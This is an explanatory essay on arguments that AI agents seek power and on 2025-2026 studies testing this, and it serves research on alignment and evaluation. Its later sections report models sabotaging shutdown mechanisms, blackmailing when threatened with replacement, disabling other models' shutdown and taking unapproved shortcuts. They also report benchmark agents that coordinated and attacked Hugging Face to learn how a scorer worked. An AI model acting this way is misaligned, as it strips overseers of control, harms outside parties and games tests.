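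Turner still considers the later theorems, which he proved with Tadepalli, informative about systems that do make decisions according to how much of something they care about will result. The dispute is about which training methods produce such systems. In a comment on Turner's essay *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong*, a reader asked about training powerful systems for a very long time on tasks that reward only the outcome, until they learn to pursue particular outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Such training would make the first assumption, that the system consistently pursues goals, much more reasonable, but it wouldn't make those goals random.

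### Useful, pursued, and pursued to a catastrophic degree

So far, the question has been whether a system would seek power at all. Thorstad thinks that arguments for catastrophic risk from AI need a good deal more than this, and that writers often pass from a weak claim to a strong one without noticing. He separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would make success more likely for a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
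- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Realization doesn't imply Goal Pursuit. Goal Pursuit doesn't imply the catastrophic version either. Most people want to be paid every month, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks people don't try to rule the world partly because they wouldn't succeed, but also because most of them find the prospect unappealing.

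The first step resembles Gallow's point about becoming a billionaire, and much the same reply applies. If Thorstad dislikes robbing people, robbing the bank has low expected utility for him, and the theory correctly predicts that he won't do it. But once the outcomes specify whether anyone was robbed, inclusion doesn't rank the two options.

The same is true of absolute power. If an agent has to harm people to get it, then "nobody was ever harmed" is an outcome that its supposedly absolute power can't bring about. An agent that cares enough about that outcome will refuse the gamble at any odds. The earlier result about most agents doesn't cover such agents, because it assumes that an agent can reach its favourite outcome if the gamble succeeds.

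The best reply to the second step is that an agent doesn't need to be indifferent to people to be dangerous. Suppose doing nothing gives an agent its middle outcome, which it values at 0.5, while a bid for absolute power has an 80% chance of its best outcome, valued at 1, and a 20% chance of its worst, valued at 0. The bid is worth 0.8, so the agent will still go ahead if disempowering people counts against it by less than 0.3. An agent with a modest concern for people could therefore behave much like one with none, if it had enough to gain.

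Thorstad anticipates something like this. He points out that a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is technically misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a system must give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people in some ways, or value what it could feasibly achieve elsewhere so much that this harm hardly counts. He asks for a reason to expect training to go that badly wrong. He accepts that simple systems have learned faulty goals, as when a game-playing agent learned to hoard keys instead of opening chests. But he doubts that a system with broad knowledge of human affairs would make comparable mistakes about human survival.

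Thorstad illustrates this with a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine being such a system with that aim. It proposed sensible research, and when he suggested infecting everyone, it refused and explained why this would be wrong.

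That is some evidence that language models understand what people would object to, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do. A system can understand an objection without giving it much weight, and a model has nothing to gain by causing harm in a conversation. Some researchers have run more relevant tests, which let models act.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues support the claim that many agents would avoid shutdown, which isn't a reason to think that they would try to take over. Avoiding shutdown matters a great deal if an agent is already trying to take over, because people then can't simply switch it off. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that patient agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. One could reply to Thorstad that an agent has a reason to take away people's ability to shut it down, and so to want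 some power over some people. Whether it needs power over everyone depends on how determined they are to stop it, and on what it would lose by fighting them. Gallow, for example, thinks that disempowering people could leave an agent with fewer possibilities, since there would be fewer others to interact with.

### What permuted goals say about an actual agent

Thorstad's most general objection is that an agent is motivated by the values it has, so what it would do with other values doesn't tell us what it will do now. In the two-room example, an agent might value shutdown at 3, the upper and lower states of the left room at 2 each, and those of the right room at 1 each. That agent will shut itself down, even though it would go right if we swapped the value of shutdown with that of a state in the right room.

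He suggests that the count must be about luck. Perhaps an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have resisted it, so if developers trained many similar agents, a good number would resist. The theorems don't support this because they don't represent training, and Thorstad's example of the old lady shows why this omission matters.

Krakovna and Kramar offer the kind of link that Thorstad says is missing. They assume that, in states far from anything in training, the permuted values were as likely as the actual ones. If training left those values entirely to chance, Thorstad's objection would fail in those states. But the mouse and the CoinRun agent both carried something over from training, so his objection still holds in a weaker form. Training can leave an agent's goals uncertain without making all the permutations equally likely.

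Tarsney could reply that his probabilities describe an observer's ignorance, not an agent's near misses. But only an observer who had never heard of human morality could reasonably think that a stranger was as likely to rob an old lady as to help her.

The objection does not affect one kind of prediction. When failure is unlikely enough, every agent with any preferences gambles for absolute power, and an observer can check this for each agent separately without permuting anything. The same is true of any choice that satisfies interior inclusion. These predictions could still fail for an agent that cares about something the description of the outcomes leaves out.

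### Agents that dislike seeking power

Some agents may dislike the act of seeking power itself. Tarsney suggested that this needn't change which option is more likely, since an observer who doesn't know the agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction.

For options related by inclusion, he is right if the agent's attraction or aversion to seeking power is independent of its other goals. The agent never loses by taking the larger option, and its feelings about seeking power are as likely to favour that option as to oppose it, so it takes the larger option at least half the time. But the prediction can become very weak. Suppose the larger option is worth 0.2 more to an agent, and its feelings about seeking power are equally likely to add any amount between −1 and 1. The agent then takes the larger option with a probability of only 60%, whereas without those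 feelings it would be certain to take it.

In practice, feelings about control needn't balance. Developers can try to train systems to dislike taking control, and rewarding systems only for results might have the opposite effect. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, by Thornley, Roman and colleagues, proposes a reward function that trains agents to pursue their goals effectively for however long they run, but to choose at random between longer and shorter runs. The idea is that an agent with no preference about how long it runs has no reason to resist shutdown. Such an agent doesn't fit Tarsney's framework, in which utilities compare every pair of outcomes, including long runs with short ones.

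An aversion to seeking power can also be strong enough to stop an agent in ordinary cases but fail when the gain is unusually large. Take the agent that values its middle outcome at 0.5, and suppose its aversion subtracts 0.3 from the value of any option that involves seeking power. If modest power would raise the chance of its favourite outcome from one in three to 60%, the gain is 0.2, so the agent declines. Absolute power would add 0.5, so it accepts. Someone who had watched it turn down modest amounts of power many times would have no warning of this. The aversion prevents power-seeking in every case only if it outweighs the most the agent could gain.

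### Unranked choices can still be dangerous

When neither option ranks above the other, the observer's assumptions don't determine which one the agent is more likely to choose, though the agent itself may have no doubt. The probability that it grabs power could be 1% or 99%, depending on where its goals came from, so the lack of a ranking doesn't refute the argument for power-seeking or give us reason to worry less.

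An agent can also be unsafe even if it is more likely to leave power alone than to take it. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Much smaller chances add up over repeated choices. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a dangerous choice on each of 100 independent occasions, it has a 63% chance of making at least one, even if a ranking correctly places the harmless option first every time.

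An agent can also do harm without seeking power. It may want a harmful outcome for its own sake, or someone may instruct it to cause one, and a ranking of options by power covers neither case. A developer who needs the chance of disaster to be below one in a thousand therefore has to find out what the agent wants or limit what it can do.

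## What tests of present AI models show

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups offered language models choices to find out what they wanted, and some reported models that resisted shutdown or took resources without permission. A single choice of this kind can't confirm a ranking. If a model with one goal picks survival over shutdown, that shows at most that survival is better for that one goal, which was not in dispute.

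To test a ranking, researchers would have to change the model's goal while offering the same options. They would also have to vary the convergent instrumental goal being tested, since a model might treat survival and computing power differently. And they would have to vary what the model must give up to gain power, because an agent that takes power when it gives up nothing may refuse it otherwise.

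The cause of the behaviour matters too. A model that disables its off switch may have worked out that it needs to keep running to achieve its goal. It may just be obeying an instruction to finish the task. It may be imitating the many stories in its training text about machines that resist being shut down. Or it may have detected that it is being tested and be doing what the testers seem to want.

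| Explanation | A change that should affect the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Making the means useless for the goal, or more expensive |
| Following the task instruction | Saying which instruction has priority |
| Imitation of training text | Telling a different story with the same options and results |
| Recognition of a test | Making the situation look more or less like a test |

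These explanations can overlap. An instruction to finish a task gives the model a goal, and instrumental reasoning can start from there.

### Shutdown during a series of maths problems

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged the mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often.

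Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit its answers at the end, so shutting down would stop it from completing the task. The researchers ran each condition 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately either asked for the next problem or obeyed the final shutdown instruction. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as resistance, so a model that paused to save its work would pass Palisade's test but fail DeepMind's.

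| Condition | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| The shutdown notice comes without warning | 7% |
| The instructions warn of a shutdown and tell the model to comply | 84% |
| The instructions say that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. This doesn't rule out rare resistance, since a model that resisted 0.3% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of complying in all of 1,000 runs.

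DeepMind concluded that the main cause was ambiguity about which instruction came first. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The reasoning also showed signs of suspicion that the situation was a test. Doubts about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge appeared in a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning and in 89% of the smaller number with one. Palisade's own follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's.

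A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that this is compatible with the instrumental explanation. The commenter argued that a model that resists shutdown because it has maths to finish is reasoning just like Omohundro's chess robot, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that the results could be explained by narrow convergence, in which a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task, without a general tendency to preserve itself that it might pick up in training. The commenter answered that the instrumental argument had never depended on anything more, because a convergent goal is one that helps with a great many tasks.

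The commenter seems right about what the argument requires, but the last condition in the table still matters for a ranking, because an observer who ranked survival above shutdown would have been right about the first condition but wrong about the last. In the last condition, the model has already submitted its answers, so shutdown can no longer affect the task. By Tarsney's argument, a model that cared about anything else it could influence would usually still prefer to keep running, but none of the three models acted that way. They may have had no further goals, given more weight to the instruction, or seen no loss in one sandbox closing, as Bostrom expected of software that can easily copy itself.

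### Replacement, and the survival of other models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied more dramatic situations and found that models from every major developer it tested would sometimes blackmail people or spy on a company when they had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals, according to its summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). According to a forum post, *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a threat of replacement alone sometimes led to blackmail, and explicit warnings didn't stop it.

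Ambiguous instructions don't easily explain blackmail when a model is threatened only with replacement. A model that cared only about its work would have no reason to resist a replacement that would carry on the same work. But imitation and test recognition are more plausible explanations here than in the maths problems. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *Instrumental Choices* that the companies were fictional and that the models behaved differently when researchers manipulated their awareness of being in a test.

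Some models also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if the two had a friendly history. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the prompts hadn't stressed the importance of completing any goal. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never sabotaged anything to save themselves when the prompts left out such language.

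The high rate isn't good evidence that models treat survival as a means to an end. Another model's survival needn't help with the task at hand, and a model might well protect another because it has learned from human writing how people treat friendly colleagues. Researchers could test this by making the other model a hindrance to the task. If the first model still protected it, task-directed reasoning wouldn't be the explanation.

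In a simulation, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) set survival against an assigned task. Agents were told to fetch treasure that they could reach only by crossing lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instructions every time. This is consistent with simple obedience, but also with an agent that wants the treasure and values its survival only as a means of reaching it.

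### Benchmarks of instrumental goals

The benchmark InstrumentalEval has 76 written tasks on topics such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second model judges whether each answer contains instrumental reasoning. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to follow a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes such reasoning more common, as one might expect of training that rewards results.

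The judge found instrumental reasoning in 25.0% of answers after the model had learned from example answers, and in 38.2% after it had also learned from comparisons between pairs of answers. During reinforcement learning, which came next, the figure peaked early at 46.1% and fell to 11.8% by the end, so more than half of the rise came before that stage. The peak figure is uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at that point, little better than chance, compared with 88% at the end. The tasks stayed the same, so the change came from training. But the model only had to write an answer, so the scores don't measure what it would do or give up, and Alparslan and colleagues caution that a positive score doesn't establish an internal goal.

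In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave them a total of 2,800 maintenance tasks. Each task could be done with ordinary permissions, though extra access could be an advantage. In some conditions, the instructions threatened the model with termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. After correcting for errors by the AI judges, Azarm and colleagues estimated that the models sought power in 0 to about 5% of cases, depending on the model. The judges caught every case when the prompts explicitly asked for power-seeking, so the low rates weren't simply due to the judges missing it.

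These low rates are only weak evidence against the instrumental argument, because a model whose only goal is to finish its task gains little from extra access if the ordinary route works. The result suggests that the models either had no strong further use for the access or respected the limits on their job, but it doesn't show which.

### When the permitted route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* tests more directly whether usefulness causes the behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a model has to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget. It can cut costs and request an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. The researchers created eight versions of every task and ran each model three times on each version, 1,680 runs in total.

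The models took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table gives the number for each version, with some counts calculated from the differences and totals reported in the paper.

| Version of the task | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with a vague rule | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
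| The same, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The clearest evidence of instrumental behaviour comes from the two versions that permit the shortcut, where the models took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. Critical stakes and existential language made almost no difference, although dramatic language would probably have mattered more if the models had been imitating stories about rogue machines. In the transcripts, the researchers found only 11 clear cases of a model recognising the test, and in 10 of them it didn't take the shortcut. A model could still suspect a test without writing it down.

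The models were pursuing their assigned task. In 74 of the 83 shortcut cases that a separate transcript review supported, they had tried the official route first. Blocking that route increased shortcut use the most, but even then the models did not take the shortcut in 82% of runs. If finishing the task had been their only goal, capable models would have taken the shortcut nearly every time.

In one version of the budget task, safe savings fell 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both had the same assigned goal and options, so something else must explain their different choices, such as how much weight each gave to the rule. Inclusion doesn't rank either option above the other once the outcomes specify whether the model broke a rule. An observer who knew the assigned task but not how much weight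 each model gave to the rule couldn't have predicted both choices.

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. Each task pairs a different goal with a different shortcut, so the results can't show how well one shortcut serves different goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness for a task doesn't establish convergence across final goals.

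*SchemeArena* (2026) tested models with and without an explicit long-term goal. Adding the goal raised the rate of scheming to between 74% and 81% in four older models, and adding pressure as well made little further difference. But this comparison does not show what happens when one goal replaces another, which is what a ranking depends on.

### What a model gives up to avoid replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring how much a model would give up to preserve itself. The researchers gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores up to five percentage points better on standard tests. Each model judged each scenario twice, once in the role of the existing system and once in the role of its replacement. The researchers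 then counted how often a model recommended keeping the existing system when it played that system but replacing it when it played the replacement.

A consistent adviser would never do this, however it weighed the drawbacks of switching. Most of the models did it more than 40% of the time. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and they fell as the replacement's advantage grew. If we treat the lost performance as what a model gives up to stay in service, the models made that trade less often as the loss grew.

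Role-playing could also produce this pattern, which looks like a demand curve for survival. A lawyer who argues for whichever side hires her would also score highly, and would concede more often when the evidence against her client was overwhelming. When the researchers let the model gpt-oss-20b reason at length, its rate fell from 69.8% to 37.9%. This fits role-playing better than calculation, because if the model had been working out that survival serves its goals, more time to think should have made that conclusion easier to reach.

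The models favoured themselves less when the prompt described the replacement as a continuation of themselves, and more when it described a competitor. An agent that wanted its goals to be pursued after it was replaced would behave this way, but so would a model playing the role the prompt suggested. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have to state a final goal and vary how well the replacement would serve it. As in the earlier example of a system choosing between new goals and a successor, neither option includes the other, so a partial ranking wouldn't have predicted the choice.

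### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they had to break into programs using one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30% to 40% of the programs. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators had access to the agents' messages and written reasoning.

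The agents gathered information, passwords and computing access, much as you would expect from Bostrom's list. But they seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in its tests. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although it may have been near the end of its run.

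The agents also did not always put their own survival first. Some risked failing their tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information about the scorer for the other agents. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after concluding that its own prospects were already close to zero. Another dropped a risky experiment because it estimated that the chance of any benefit was below 5% and the chance of spoiling its own task was perhaps more than 20%. In these cases, convergent goals conflicted, and how much an agent stood to lose affected its decision.

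The original instructions allowed only the specified flaw, and the agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds, so obedience to those instructions doesn't explain it. But the agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. A researcher told METR that some of the agents' training had involved working with other agents. They may also have been imitating one another, since over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours quickly joined in.

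The agents knew that they were being scored, and this seems to have made their behaviour worse. They attacked a real company to do well on a test, which is harder to dismiss as a performance for the testers than bad behaviour in a simulated office. The evidence about their motives is limited, because METR relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced a decision.

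An observer who knew only that information and access are widely useful might have expected the agents to look for both. But predicting that the agents would attack Hugging Face, or sacrifice their own runs, would have required knowing what they believed about the scorer and how much they cared about a passing score.

### A test that could check a ranking

None of these studies measures how models trade one convergent means against another across many goals. A suitable test could have three possible outcomes, such as three reports that a model might deliver, and define each goal by the points it assigns to them. The best report would earn 1 point, the worst 0, and the third 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Assigning these values to the reports in every possible way gives 24 goals. The model would face the same options under all of them.

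Some pairs would consist of an option and a larger one that includes it. No goal should make a model prefer the smaller option, so if models often gave up points to get it, they wouldn't be behaving like expected utility maximizers with the assigned goals. In other pairs, the theory implies that the choice should change with the goal. For example, a model could choose between ruling out one report and raising the chance of another, with the probabilities from Tarsney's proof. Its choice should switch when the middle report is worth more than 1/3. The robot truck's choice between scanning its crates and saving its fuel would similarly test a conflict between information and resources, and the switch should come at 1/4.

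Researchers could then vary how many points a model must give up to keep running. Suppose a model has solved six of ten problems, each worth one point, and is permitted either to shut down or to give up some of those points and continue. If its only goal is to score points and it expects to solve the other four problems, it should give up as many as three points to continue, be indifferent at four, and refuse at five. A model that gives up five has some reason to keep running besides the task, which would be evidence of the general tendency that DeepMind's experiment couldn't measure. A model that won't give up even one point may have a preference against resisting shutdown, or may not have worked out that continuing would raise its score.

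To separate the rival explanations, a test should explicitly permit every option in its instructions and make the means useless in some versions, as *Instrumental Choices* did. Each choice should also appear in several stories with the same points and probabilities. If a model protects itself in a story about a rebellious computer but not in one about a photocopier contract, the story affects its choice more than the goal does. With 24 goals, eight pairs of options, four trade-off levels, three stories and ten repetitions, the test would need 23,040 short runs per model, compared with 168 in *Instrumental Choices*.

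Such a test would show whether models choose suitable means to the goals they are given, but not what goals they acquire in training. An observer needs to know those acquired goals when nobody has assigned one. To find them, researchers would have to train many models in different ways, offer them all the same choices without awarding points, and record how many chose each option. If survival were the most common choice among models from one kind of training but not among models from another, the observer would still need to know how a model was trained to predict its choice.
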